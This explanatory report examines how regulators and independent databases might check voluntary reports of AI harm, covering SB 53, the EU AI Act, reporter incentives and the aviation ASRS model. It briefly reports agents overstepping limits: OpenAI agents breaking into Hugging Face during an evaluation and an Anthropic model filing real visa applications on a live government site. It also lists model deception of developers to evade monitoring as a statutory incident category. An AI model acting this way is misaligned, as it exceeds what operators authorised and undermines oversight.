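# Checking voluntary reports of AI harm before they enter a regulator's database

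## What a voluntary AI harm report is and who receives it

A voluntary AI harm report is an account of harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system allegedly contributed to, which someone sends to a regulator or an independent database without being legally required to. The reporter is whoever sends it, and may be a user, an injured person, a researcher, an employee, a rival firm or the developer itself. Some reporters are now programs. The receiving body is the agency or organisation that collects reports and keeps the database. The named company is the developer or operator of the system that the reporter blames. An incident is the real event that a report describes, and several reports may describe the same one.

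Receiving bodies want such reports because companies' own monitoring misses some harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Those people may well include the operators' own engineers, so the figure does not measure what the public contributes. But some harms are spread thinly over many users and trigger no automated alarm. Sidhu and colleagues argue that detecting these harms depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

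### Three questions about one screenshot

In a hypothetical case, a user tells a regulator that a chatbot advised him to double his dose of a heart medicine, and that he followed the advice and spent two nights in hospital. He attaches a screenshot of the conversation.

A report is genuine if a real person sent it in good faith and the screenshot shows a conversation that took place. Editing the text of a web page before taking a screenshot requires almost no skill, and one person can send the same story under ten names.

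Whether the event happened is a separate question from whether the evidence is authentic. A sincere user may have misread a warning against doubling the dose. Another may have cropped out his request for dialogue for a careless doctor in a novel. Conversely, someone who lost the original chat may mock up a picture from memory and submit it as evidence of an event that did happen.

Even if the company's logs contain the conversation and the hospital confirms the stay, the chatbot may not have caused the harm. The user might have doubled the dose anyway because he had felt worse all week, or his heart condition might have put him in hospital on the prescribed dose. Establishing causation requires medical records as well as the logs, and a judgement about what would have happened without the chatbot.

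Screening is the quick first check, in which the receiving body decides whether to reject a report, return it for more detail or examine it further. Verification comes later and means checking the report's claims against evidence, both whether the event happened and whether the AI system caused the harm. Different people hold the evidence for these two claims, and confirming that the event happened gives only weak support for the claim that the AI system caused the harm. Readers therefore learn very little from a record marked "confirmed" unless the database also specifies which claims were confirmed.

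### Where the duty to report ends

Unlike a voluntary report, a mandatory one is required by a law that specifies who must report, what they must report, and how soon. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, gives frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general models) 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a "serious incident" to be reported within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if it involves a death, and 15 days otherwise.

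Voluntary reports are harder to check than mandatory ones. A mandatory report comes from a known company that has the logs and is legally required to send it. Anyone can send a voluntary report, for any reason, and the sender often has no evidence beyond what appeared on a screen.

A company that must report some incidents can report others voluntarily. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents in their less advanced foundation models. A serious event may also fail to trigger any duty to report. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while undergoing a security evaluation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published that September by the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that California officials did not consider the break-in to meet the state's mandatory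 reporting threshold. Pho (2026) also reported the officials' position in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Any report OpenAI made to California about the break-in would therefore have been voluntary. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

A voluntary report is also narrower than information sharing between companies. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange in several directions, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority. The distinction is useful because only a notification creates a record that someone must then accept, reject or check.

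### California: an open door and an optional review

California's SB 53 created the clearest example of a government channel built for frontier AI that members of the public may use. The law required the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a way for frontier developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The channel is now running, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where both groups can submit reports confidentially.

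Whether the office must review a report depends on who sent it. Under subdivision (d) of the reporting section, in the text that CounselStack publishes, the office "shall review" reports from frontier developers and "may review" reports from members of the public, so it could leave every public submission unread without breaching that subdivision. A plausible reason is that if the office had to review everything, one person or an automated script could submit enough reports to use up its staff's time. But this makes review optional for the reports that most need checking.

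The section sets no standard of evidence or deadline for the "review", and it does not require anyone to ask the reporter or the named company any questions. Reading a developer's submission and filing it would arguably count as review.

Optional review also limits what the public can learn about incidents. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, but only those it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, confirms the first due date. Incident reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, one of the limits on public visibility that CalMatters (2025) described. If nobody reviews a report from the public, outsiders may therefore find no trace of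 it in the annual report or through a records request.

Would the heart patient's report even qualify? Almost certainly not. Sidhu and colleagues reproduce the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
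- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The statute uses "catastrophic" only for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. One man receiving bad dosage advice does not fit any category on the list. The fourth kind requires no injury, but an ordinary user would rarely be in a position to see it, though employees might. The general public can therefore submit reports, but only about a rather narrow range of incidents.

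### Washington: voluntary practices and a process still on the drawing board

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Their document uses "super intelligence" or "SI" throughout because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term therefore does not indicate how capable a given system is.

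Under the voluntary incident practices issued by NIST, NSA and CISA, a developer should first notify the parties whose systems its agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, according to an account in the National Law Review. It should also meet every legal reporting duty, such as cybersecurity reporting to CISA. After that, it should voluntarily send SI-specific information about incidents and near misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without authorization and why, not only on the fact that a system was compromised. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also separates legal duties from voluntary sharing, and adds that the last practice is to tell the public, where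 appropriate, as early as feasible.

An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Actions an attacker told the agent to take do not count as uninstructed. An incident need not hurt anyone, and Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. A control near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

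The federal definition of a near miss makes it harder to combine sources. In ordinary usage, a near miss is an event that could readily have led to harm but did not. Under the federal definition, it is an event that came close to a loss of control, which might itself have harmed nobody. Adding near misses from a federal file to those from a database that uses the ordinary sense would therefore produce a total with no clear meaning.

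Hoefer's main example is a developer's own disclosure. Anthropic asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the live form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. Anthropic itself told the government, and the department said that its systems were never compromised. A report like this is far easier to check than a stranger's screenshot. The developer has the agent's records, and the State Department runs the website that received the applications, so it can corroborate the report by looking for them without relying on Anthropic. It is much harder for an outsider to establish why the model acted as it did, and a receiving agency would rely heavily on the developer's own analysis for that.

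The White House wants something firmer than voluntary practices. On 4 October 2026, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force has 120 days to make recommendations, that a timely and comprehensive reporting process is a central priority, and that it is considering mandatory reporting. At its first formal meeting, Hoefer writes, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design that process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

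So far, the US demand that AI companies report incidents is mostly a matter of tone. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying a report by Axios, says the task force describes disclosure as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but the article specifies no means of monitoring compliance and no sanction. Until a statute or binding rule backs the demand, reports that companies send in response are still voluntary in the sense used here, even if withholding them may be unwise. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page run by a software vendor, says the task force is also urging agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents. That would change companies' incentives considerably, but the claim needs confirmation from a better source.

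None of this gives the heart patient anywhere to send a report, because the practices are meant for organisations that train and evaluate agents, and Michael's brief concerns reports from AI laboratories.

### The European Union: complaints about breaches

The EU AI Act comes closer to helping him. Article 85 allows any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the rules on products already on sale. The complainant need not be a customer or have suffered harm. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. This is a stronger commitment than California's "may review", but it does not require the authority to investigate each complaint or answer its sender.

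An Article 85 complaint must allege a breach of the Act, and harm alone is not a breach. The heart patient would have to argue that the chatbot's provider or operator violated a specific obligation, and a wrong answer about medicine may not violate any. An authority assessing his complaint therefore faces a legal question in addition to the three factual ones.

Article 89 serves a narrower group. Downstream providers (companies that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model) may complain to the EU's AI Office that the provider of a general-purpose model has infringed the Act. The complaint must be "duly reasoned" and give a point of contact for the model's provider, the relevant facts, the provisions at issue and the grounds for believing that the provider broke them. A clinic-software firm whose product began giving dangerous doses after a model update could file such a complaint,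 and would probably include test results.

The third route is for the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. The alert must set out facts and reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, including requesting information from the provider, but is not obliged to.

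All three articles have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. In late 2026 Europeans can therefore already complain, but many of the obligations they might invoke do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In practice this also delays the incident reports required by Article 73, because they concern high-risk systems. Article 55 separately requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

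### The independent databases

Independent databases have a lower threshold for entry than government ones, but their operators have fewer powers and cannot compel a company to hand over a log.

The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Anyone may submit to it. The AIID uses "incident report" to mean a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, which an editor attaches to a numbered incident. The heart patient's private complaint would therefore not fit well until he or a journalist had published it.

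Atherton and McGregor (2026) state in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database (AIID) records publicly documented allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". They ask editors to distinguish allegations from established facts, using terms such as "reportedly" where the evidence calls for them. They also warn that "implicated" does not mean that a technical defect has been proven or that the developer broke the law. Editors use judgement about what to include and check each entry against its source. An AIID record is good evidence that somebody publicly made the allegation, but how well it supports any further claim depends on the attached source.

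The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that finds cases by scanning reputable news media. A reporter or editor has therefore usually looked at the story first, but harms those outlets didn't cover are missing. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) takes submissions from the public, as Sidhu and colleagues note, and includes events that only potentially cause harm.

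Two more collections often appear in the same lists but record something other than incidents. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) catalogues ways that models and systems can fail, which a researcher may demonstrate before anyone is harmed. MITRE ATLAS, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, illustrated with case studies. A vulnerability is in one respect easier to verify than an incident, because a second researcher can try to reproduce it, but reproducing it does not show that it has harmed anyone.

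These bodies define incidents differently. The AIID and AIAAIC accept events that stopped short of harm, while the OECD's definition and the EU's "serious incident" require that harm occurred. The same event can therefore count as an incident for one body but not for another, even before anyone checks the facts.

### No published procedure for checking

No AI regulator is known to have published a procedure for verifying voluntary reports of harm, or an error rate for one. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the channels are young and an agency may keep an internal manual. But the Cal OES page describes how to submit a report and gives no method for checking it, and other evidence from autumn 2026 suggests the work has hardly begun.

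*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the design choices California makes at the start of implementation. The title comes from an approach first outlined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in which companies design and disclose their own risk management and government has the power to verify their claims. That approach was developed for companies' claims about themselves. Verifying an outsider's claim about a company is different because it requires access to evidence that the outsider does not have.

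Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, that no standards exist for AI incidents and that transparency efforts will be unreliable until someone develops standards for reporting incidents and analysing them afterwards. Federal officials seem to be at a similar stage. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, has discussed how government might independently verify companies' safety claims, possibly with outside auditors (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). NIST still plans to examine what AI-specific reporting needs, including how guidance should treat technical evidence and the context of an incident (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

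## Who sends reports and what they stand to gain

A receiving body without a tested way to check a report can at least ask who sent it and what that person gains if others believe it. *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts reporting by legal position into mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting and "citizen reporting", which comes from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Sorting by motive is more useful for checking, because motive gives some idea of how a report is likely to be wrong, though it does not show that the report is wrong. Most people who report have some interest in the outcome, so a body that rejected every interested report would have few left.

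The table lists distortions to look for. They follow from each reporter's position and are not measured rates.

| Reporter | Possible gain | Likely distortion | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A fix, a refund, attention | Cropped conversation, occasionally an invented one | Full conversation compared with the company's log |
| Injured person and lawyer | Compensation | Silence about other causes; filing timed to suit a lawsuit | Medical records from before the event; court filings |
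| Rival company | Lost sales or delay for a competitor | Exaggeration from unrealistic tests | Independent test under normal conditions |
| Investor betting against the company | A fall in the share price | Alarming selection of facts, timed around a trade | Dated trading positions; the raw data |
| Researcher or bounty hunter | Payment, publication, reputation | Laboratory failure presented as real-world harm | Reproduction, with the number of failed attempts |
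| Employee | Public safety, a reward, leverage in a dispute | Partial view; silence about the employee's own role | Dated internal documents; separate interviews |
| Campaign group | Policy change, publicity, donations | Selection of the most shocking cases | Contact with the affected person; how the group chose the case |
| Developer | Goodwill, leniency, the first account of events | Omission, delay, a flattering explanation | Complete logs; records held by affected outsiders |

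### Users, injured people and campaign groups

A user who only wants a bad answer fixed has little reason to invent one. But once the heart patient hires a lawyer, compensation depends on his story, and both he and the lawyer have a reason to leave out that he had felt worse all week. His earlier medical records would probably show that he had, if he agrees to release them.

Money can also keep people from reporting real harm. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), a comparison of nine US industries, Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep product defects out of public view. An injured person who settles early may never file a report.

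Campaign groups choose cases that support their point. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. Whatever the group's motive, a record of the conversation can show whether ChatGPT produced that text. But a regulator can't use a case picked for its shock value to judge how often such errors happen.

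A regulator still has good reason to take reports from all these people, because they know different things. The longer version of the nine-industry comparison, Wei and Heim (2025), cites a study of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff had sent 7 per cent of the reports in the database of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and had added information to another 7 per cent that duplicated reports from elsewhere. When reporters with different motives independently describe the same event, they corroborate each other's accounts.

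### Rivals and investors

AI reporting channels are new, and some of the best-documented cases of rivals and investors using a safety channel come from US drug regulation. Anyone may file a "citizen petition" asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act on a drug. The drug maker ViroPharma filed one against companies that wanted to sell generic copies of its antibiotic Vancocin. In a 2017 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that ViroPharma had made 43 submissions to the FDA to delay the copies. The FDA had rejected the petition in 2012 and approved generic versions the same day. The courts later dismissed the commission's case because the conduct had already ended, so they never decided whether the petitioning was a sham. ViroPharma stood to profit from every month the FDA spent considering its objections, even if they failed.

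Valisure, an online pharmacy that tested medicines before selling them, had a commercial reason to find fault with drugs that other pharmacies sold untested. In September 2019 it petitioned the FDA about NDMA, a probable carcinogen, in the heartburn drug ranitidine (sold as Zantac). The FDA objected that Valisure's high-temperature test itself generated NDMA. But the agency's own tests showed that NDMA built up in ranitidine during storage, and in April 2020 it asked manufacturers to withdraw every ranitidine product from the US market. A second laboratory had to test the drug with a different method to establish that Valisure was right about the hazard but had badly overstated the quantity.

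Investors who stand to gain from a report can also be right. In August 2021 a lawyer petitioned the FDA to halt trials of an Alzheimer's drug made by Cassava Sciences, alleging that someone had manipulated the research behind it. His clients were two scientists who had shorted Cassava's stock and would profit if its price fell. The FDA denied the petition in February 2022 because a citizen petition was the wrong way to request an investigation, and it took no position on the allegations. In September 2024 Cassava agreed to pay $40 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that it had misled investors about trial results, without admitting or denying them. Two months later the drug failed a large trial. The failed trial does not prove manipulation, but the settlement supports at least part of the complaint. A database that marked the petition only as "rejected" in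 2022 would have misled its readers, because the FDA had not ruled on the allegations.

A short seller was also behind the petition alleging sudden acceleration in Teslas, which US regulators rejected.

A rival may be more interested in getting information than in doing damage. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn that publishing only totals would not fully protect confidential reports. Suppose a database shows four incidents in a narrow category, and a company knows it submitted three of them. It can infer that someone else had the fourth, and if only one competitor makes that kind of system, it can identify that competitor. This attack is theoretical, and the paper gives no example of anyone carrying it out.

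### Researchers, employees and developers

Researchers and bounty hunters (people who look for flaws in return for a reward) usually bring evidence that others can reproduce. They may exaggerate a flaw's severity, since payment or publication may depend on it. A failure that took 400 attempts to produce in a laboratory may appear in the report as an everyday danger. Rewards also attract weak claims, and some software projects have received large numbers of machine-written bug reports.

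An employee may be the only person willing to reveal that a company ignored a warning. That employee may also be fighting a dismissal or have made the decision that went wrong, but neither would show that the claim is false. Checking the claim against a dated internal document is usually a better test than judging the employee's character.

The main risk with reports from developers is omission, because the developer holds the evidence of whatever it left out. Wei and Heim give an example from data security, where US state laws made reporting mandatory. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. If companies use gaps in a mandatory rule this way, a receiving body should expect voluntary disclosures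 to be selective too.

According to GovAI, the public has learned of recent AI agent incidents from developers' own disclosures, but also from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators. Some incidents led to voluntary investigations that produced concrete lessons but were too limited in scope to answer important questions.

### When a false report pays

A simple model shows how far penalties can help. Suppose a false report earns its sender a gain G if nobody detects it and costs a penalty L if somebody does. If the probability of detection is q, the sender's expected payoff is (1 − q)G − qL. Lying stops paying when

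L > G(1 − q)/q.

With G = 100, the penalty must exceed 900 if the receiving body detects one false report in ten (q = 0.1). If it detects half of them (q = 0.5), any penalty above 100 is enough.

The formula assumes that a liar who is caught loses the gain. But a company that wins the kind of delay ViroPharma sought keeps the extra sales whatever the regulator eventually decides, and a short seller can close a position before anyone has checked the claim. When liars keep the gain even if caught, the penalty must exceed G/q, which is 1,000 at q = 0.1 and 200 at q = 0.5. If the receiving body cannot trace the reporter, L is effectively zero. The sender then profits from a false report unless sending it costs more than the expected gain.

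Penalties for lying also fall on honest people, or at least deter them from reporting. Let B be the value of reporting to an honest user, c the time and trouble of filling in the form, r the chance that the receiving body mistakes her report for a lie, and L the penalty. She reports only if B > c + rL. Suppose B = 10, c = 5 and r = 0.01. If the penalty is 900, her expected penalty is 9, which exceeds B − c = 5, so she doesn't report. If the penalty is 100, her expected penalty is only 1, so she reports.

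With these numbers, the honest reporter will report only while the penalty stays below 500. At q = 0.1, deterring the liar takes a penalty above 900, which would silence her too. At q = 0.5, any penalty between 100 and 500 deters him and still lets her report. Better detection therefore makes it possible to deter him without silencing her, which a harsher penalty cannot do, provided that the extra checks do not add to her burden. If they double the burden of the form to 10, she will not report even when there is no penalty.

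The numbers are invented, and few people calculate like this before filling in a form, but fear of legal consequences does seem to matter. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected those reports from discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. What the physicians would actually do may differ from what they said.

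### Changing the incentives

A penalty for false reports harms honest reporters least when it applies only to people who knowingly make false statements. US federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. A user who misread a chatbot's warning has not committed this crime. California's SB 53 similarly prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

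A reporting form can easily include a declaration of interest that asks whether the reporter works for a competitor of the company named in the report, holds a financial position in that company, is suing it, or expects payment for the report. Some people will lie in the declaration, but jobs, lawsuits and share trades leave records, so a lie there is often easier to prove than a lie about a private conversation.

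Whistleblower protection makes honest reporting less risky for employees by prohibiting retaliation. SB 53's special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team would have to rely on more general employment law. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear whistleblower protections along with safe harbours for outside evaluators, which are promises not to punish or sue someone whose conduct meets stated conditions. A researcher might, for example, test a model in good faith without fear of a lawsuit over the company's terms of use.

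GovAI wants regulators to pilot safe harbours for developers as well, to encourage candid, early reporting. A badly drafted safe harbour would let a company protect itself by sending a vague notice just before a scandal broke. Protecting only companies that give a prompt and complete account would reduce that risk, but somebody would then have to check that the account was complete.

Bounties reward liars as well as honest reporters unless the payer verifies the claim first. The SEC pays whistleblowers only when their information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million, and they receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. An invented tip earns nothing, but neither does a true tip about a minor harm, so the design would suit serious corporate misconduct better than bad dosage advice given to one patient.

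### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

US aviation has the longest experience with confidentiality and limited immunity. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

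The FAA opened a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and offered to waive discipline for people who reported promptly. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes the same problem in schemes going back to the 1940s, in which people hesitated to report their own errors to an authority that could punish them.

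The solution was to send the reports to NASA, which does not regulate pilots or airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), funded by the FAA and run by NASA, began work in April 1976. It received about 400 reports a month in its early period. In 2025 it averaged 11,000 a month, according to the trade publication AIN (2025). The jump from zero cannot be attributed to the change of recipient alone, because the FAA's deputy administrator had also insisted on strong immunity. Still, the failed first attempt suggests that a regulator's promise of leniency does little if reporters distrust the regulator.

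The immunity itself is limited. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a reporter broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the reporter's certificate if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
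- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

People can misread the word "inadvertent." Shackelford, a law firm, describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) upheld a finding that an airman's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. The FAA can also still act on a violation it discovers from another source, but it may not use the ASRS report in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names.

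NASA removes the reporter's identity from all other reports in stages. Each form has an identification strip with the reporter's contact details. Two analysts, drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and group reports about the same event. They choose some reports for full analysis, and may telephone the reporter to clarify a point and add the answer to the record. NASA then returns the time-stamped strip, which the reporter can use as proof of filing. Staff delete details that could identify anyone involved and destroy the original report. The FAA said in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

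The telephone call can clear up a confused account, and an expert caller might notice when a story makes no sense. But the call is not an investigation, and once NASA has returned the strip, it cannot ask the reporter anything more. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that ASRS "does not verify or validate reports". Instead, ASRS sends alerts to organisations that can look into a hazard, and it had sent more than 8,150 by April 2026. After one alert in 2023, an FAA office compared two of its own charts, found that they gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and arranged a correction. The office could confirm the fault without knowing who had reported it or whether that person had told the whole story.

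ASRS is much weaker as a source of statistics. The FAA cautions that some people report to reduce their own blame and that many events go unreported, so the data cannot show trends or how incidents are distributed. A drop in reports is also poor evidence of safer flying. When reports to a separate scheme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation declined during 2025, the foundation warned that employees might have been taking part less, AIN reported.

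Attempts to copy ASRS have had mixed results. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and that some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would be easier. Developers compete fiercely and guard technical information, the industry has almost no unions to help run such a scheme, and harms from general-purpose AI cross many industries.

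Pilots value immunity because they can lose their licences, and an AI company or its employees might value something similar. The heart patient broke no rule, so he would gain nothing from immunity. ASRS is therefore a better model for reports from inside AI companies than for reports from the public.

### Anonymous, confidential or named

A reporter's identity may be public, known only to certain people such as the receiving body's staff (confidential), or known to nobody (anonymous). ASRS receives reports confidentially and makes most of them anonymous once its analysts finish asking questions.

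People who report harm may want anonymity mainly because they fear reprisal. An employee may doubt that a legal ban on retaliation will protect her career, but a leak or court order cannot reveal a name that the receiving body does not hold. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* adds that the people involved are the best source on why something went wrong, and that they will generally talk if they trust the system to protect their identity and shield them from punishment.

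Almost every check is easier when reporters give their names. Staff can ask follow-up questions, notice that one person has sent ten reports, look for undisclosed interests, and penalize deliberate lying. With the patient's permission, they can also give the company his account details so that it can find the conversation. Without those details, even a cooperative company might not find it in its logs.

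How much anonymity hinders checking depends on the evidence. If an anonymous report explains how to make a model reveal passwords, an engineer can still try the method. An anonymous report that a chatbot put someone in hospital is almost impossible to check. Confidential reporting seems the better default for AI harms, with anonymity available to people who would otherwise stay silent. AI reporting forms differ on whether they allow anonymity.

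A receiving body can also question reporters without learning their names. People who want to claim an SEC award can submit a tip anonymously if a lawyer represents them, and SEC staff can then ask the lawyer questions. Few chatbot users would hire a lawyer to report a bad answer, but an online mailbox that the reporter opens with a code could also let staff ask questions anonymously, at much lower cost.

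## Designing the form and the first screen

An anonymous reporter may never answer a follow-up question, and a named one may delete the conversation with the AI or forget the date. The form is therefore often the receiving body's only chance to collect the information it needs to check the report.

### What a later check needs

The table shows how the heart patient might fill in a form designed with checking in mind. His answers are invented.

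| Field | His answer | How sure he is | What the answer lets staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, version and access route | The company's phone app; the app shows no version | App known, version unknown | Ask the company which model answered him |
| Date and time | 3 March, about 9 p.m. Pacific time | Date known, hour estimated | Narrow the search of the company's logs |
| What he asked and what came back | The whole conversation, exported from the app | Known | Compare it with the log and look for missing context |
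| Harm | Two nights in hospital after doubling his dose | Known | Compare it with hospital and prescription records |
| Evidence held | Screenshot, exported chat, discharge letter | Known | Request originals before they disappear |
| Role and interests | User; has asked a lawyer about compensation | Known | Look for a lawsuit |
| Contact details | Email address, for staff only | Known | Ask questions and get permission to approach the company |

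A product's name rarely identifies the system precisely enough, as developers explained to Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) for *FLARE-AI*, a study of AI reporting forms. Claude, for instance, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. To fix a fault, a developer needs to know the model, the version, the access route and the user's location, but most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Several developers also wanted a way to identify the exact session, such as an automatically generated link. That would help the heart patient, who cannot see the version number but could probably press a "share" button.

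A form should define the dates it asks for. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template for serious incidents asks for a start date, an end date and a detection date without formally defining them. The "end" could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. In the heart patient's case, the bad advice took seconds, the hospital stay lasted two nights, and the fault may still exist. A form should ask about the event, the harm and the fault separately.

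The description should also separate what the system did from why it did it. In the reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, reporters describe observable behaviour without causal explanations and enter suspected causes in a separate field. Staff can check "it told me to take two tablets" against a log, but not "it poisoned me".

An optional question about how often the fault recurs would help staff set priorities. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports about a model's outputs include statistics on how frequently the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so if a dangerous answer appears in 15 per cent of attempts, a checker who tries once will usually miss it. A researcher can supply such a figure, but the form shouldn't require it from a patient.

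The other question is whether the reporter has already made the problem public or is about to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that the answer was critical for setting priorities, but of the forms in the survey, only Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's asked for it. The center, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the handling of security flaws.

### Known, estimated or unknown

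Reporters will usually answer a required question even when they don't know the answer. An early version of the FLARE-AI form had no option for an unknown model, and the experts who reviewed it objected that this forced people to select the wrong model.

Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown. If the heart patient has to enter an exact time, he may type 21:00 for a conversation the company logged at 20:40, and a checker may count the difference against him. If he marks the time as estimated, the company knows to search the whole evening and the checker has no contradiction to explain.

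The proposed template offers the three options for dates, the number of people affected and economic damage, but it gives no "unknown" option for the model version. It also marks the version and the reporter's name with an asterisk, apparently to make them compulsory, so the heart patient would have to guess the version or give up on the report.

Even the best form will leave some questions unanswered. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 750 incidents to describe what editors cannot find out. Some facts exist but the reporter has no access to them, such as how the company configured the system. Others are permanently lost because nobody logged them or somebody destroyed the logs. The developer may not know them either, so legal powers to demand records would not always recover them.

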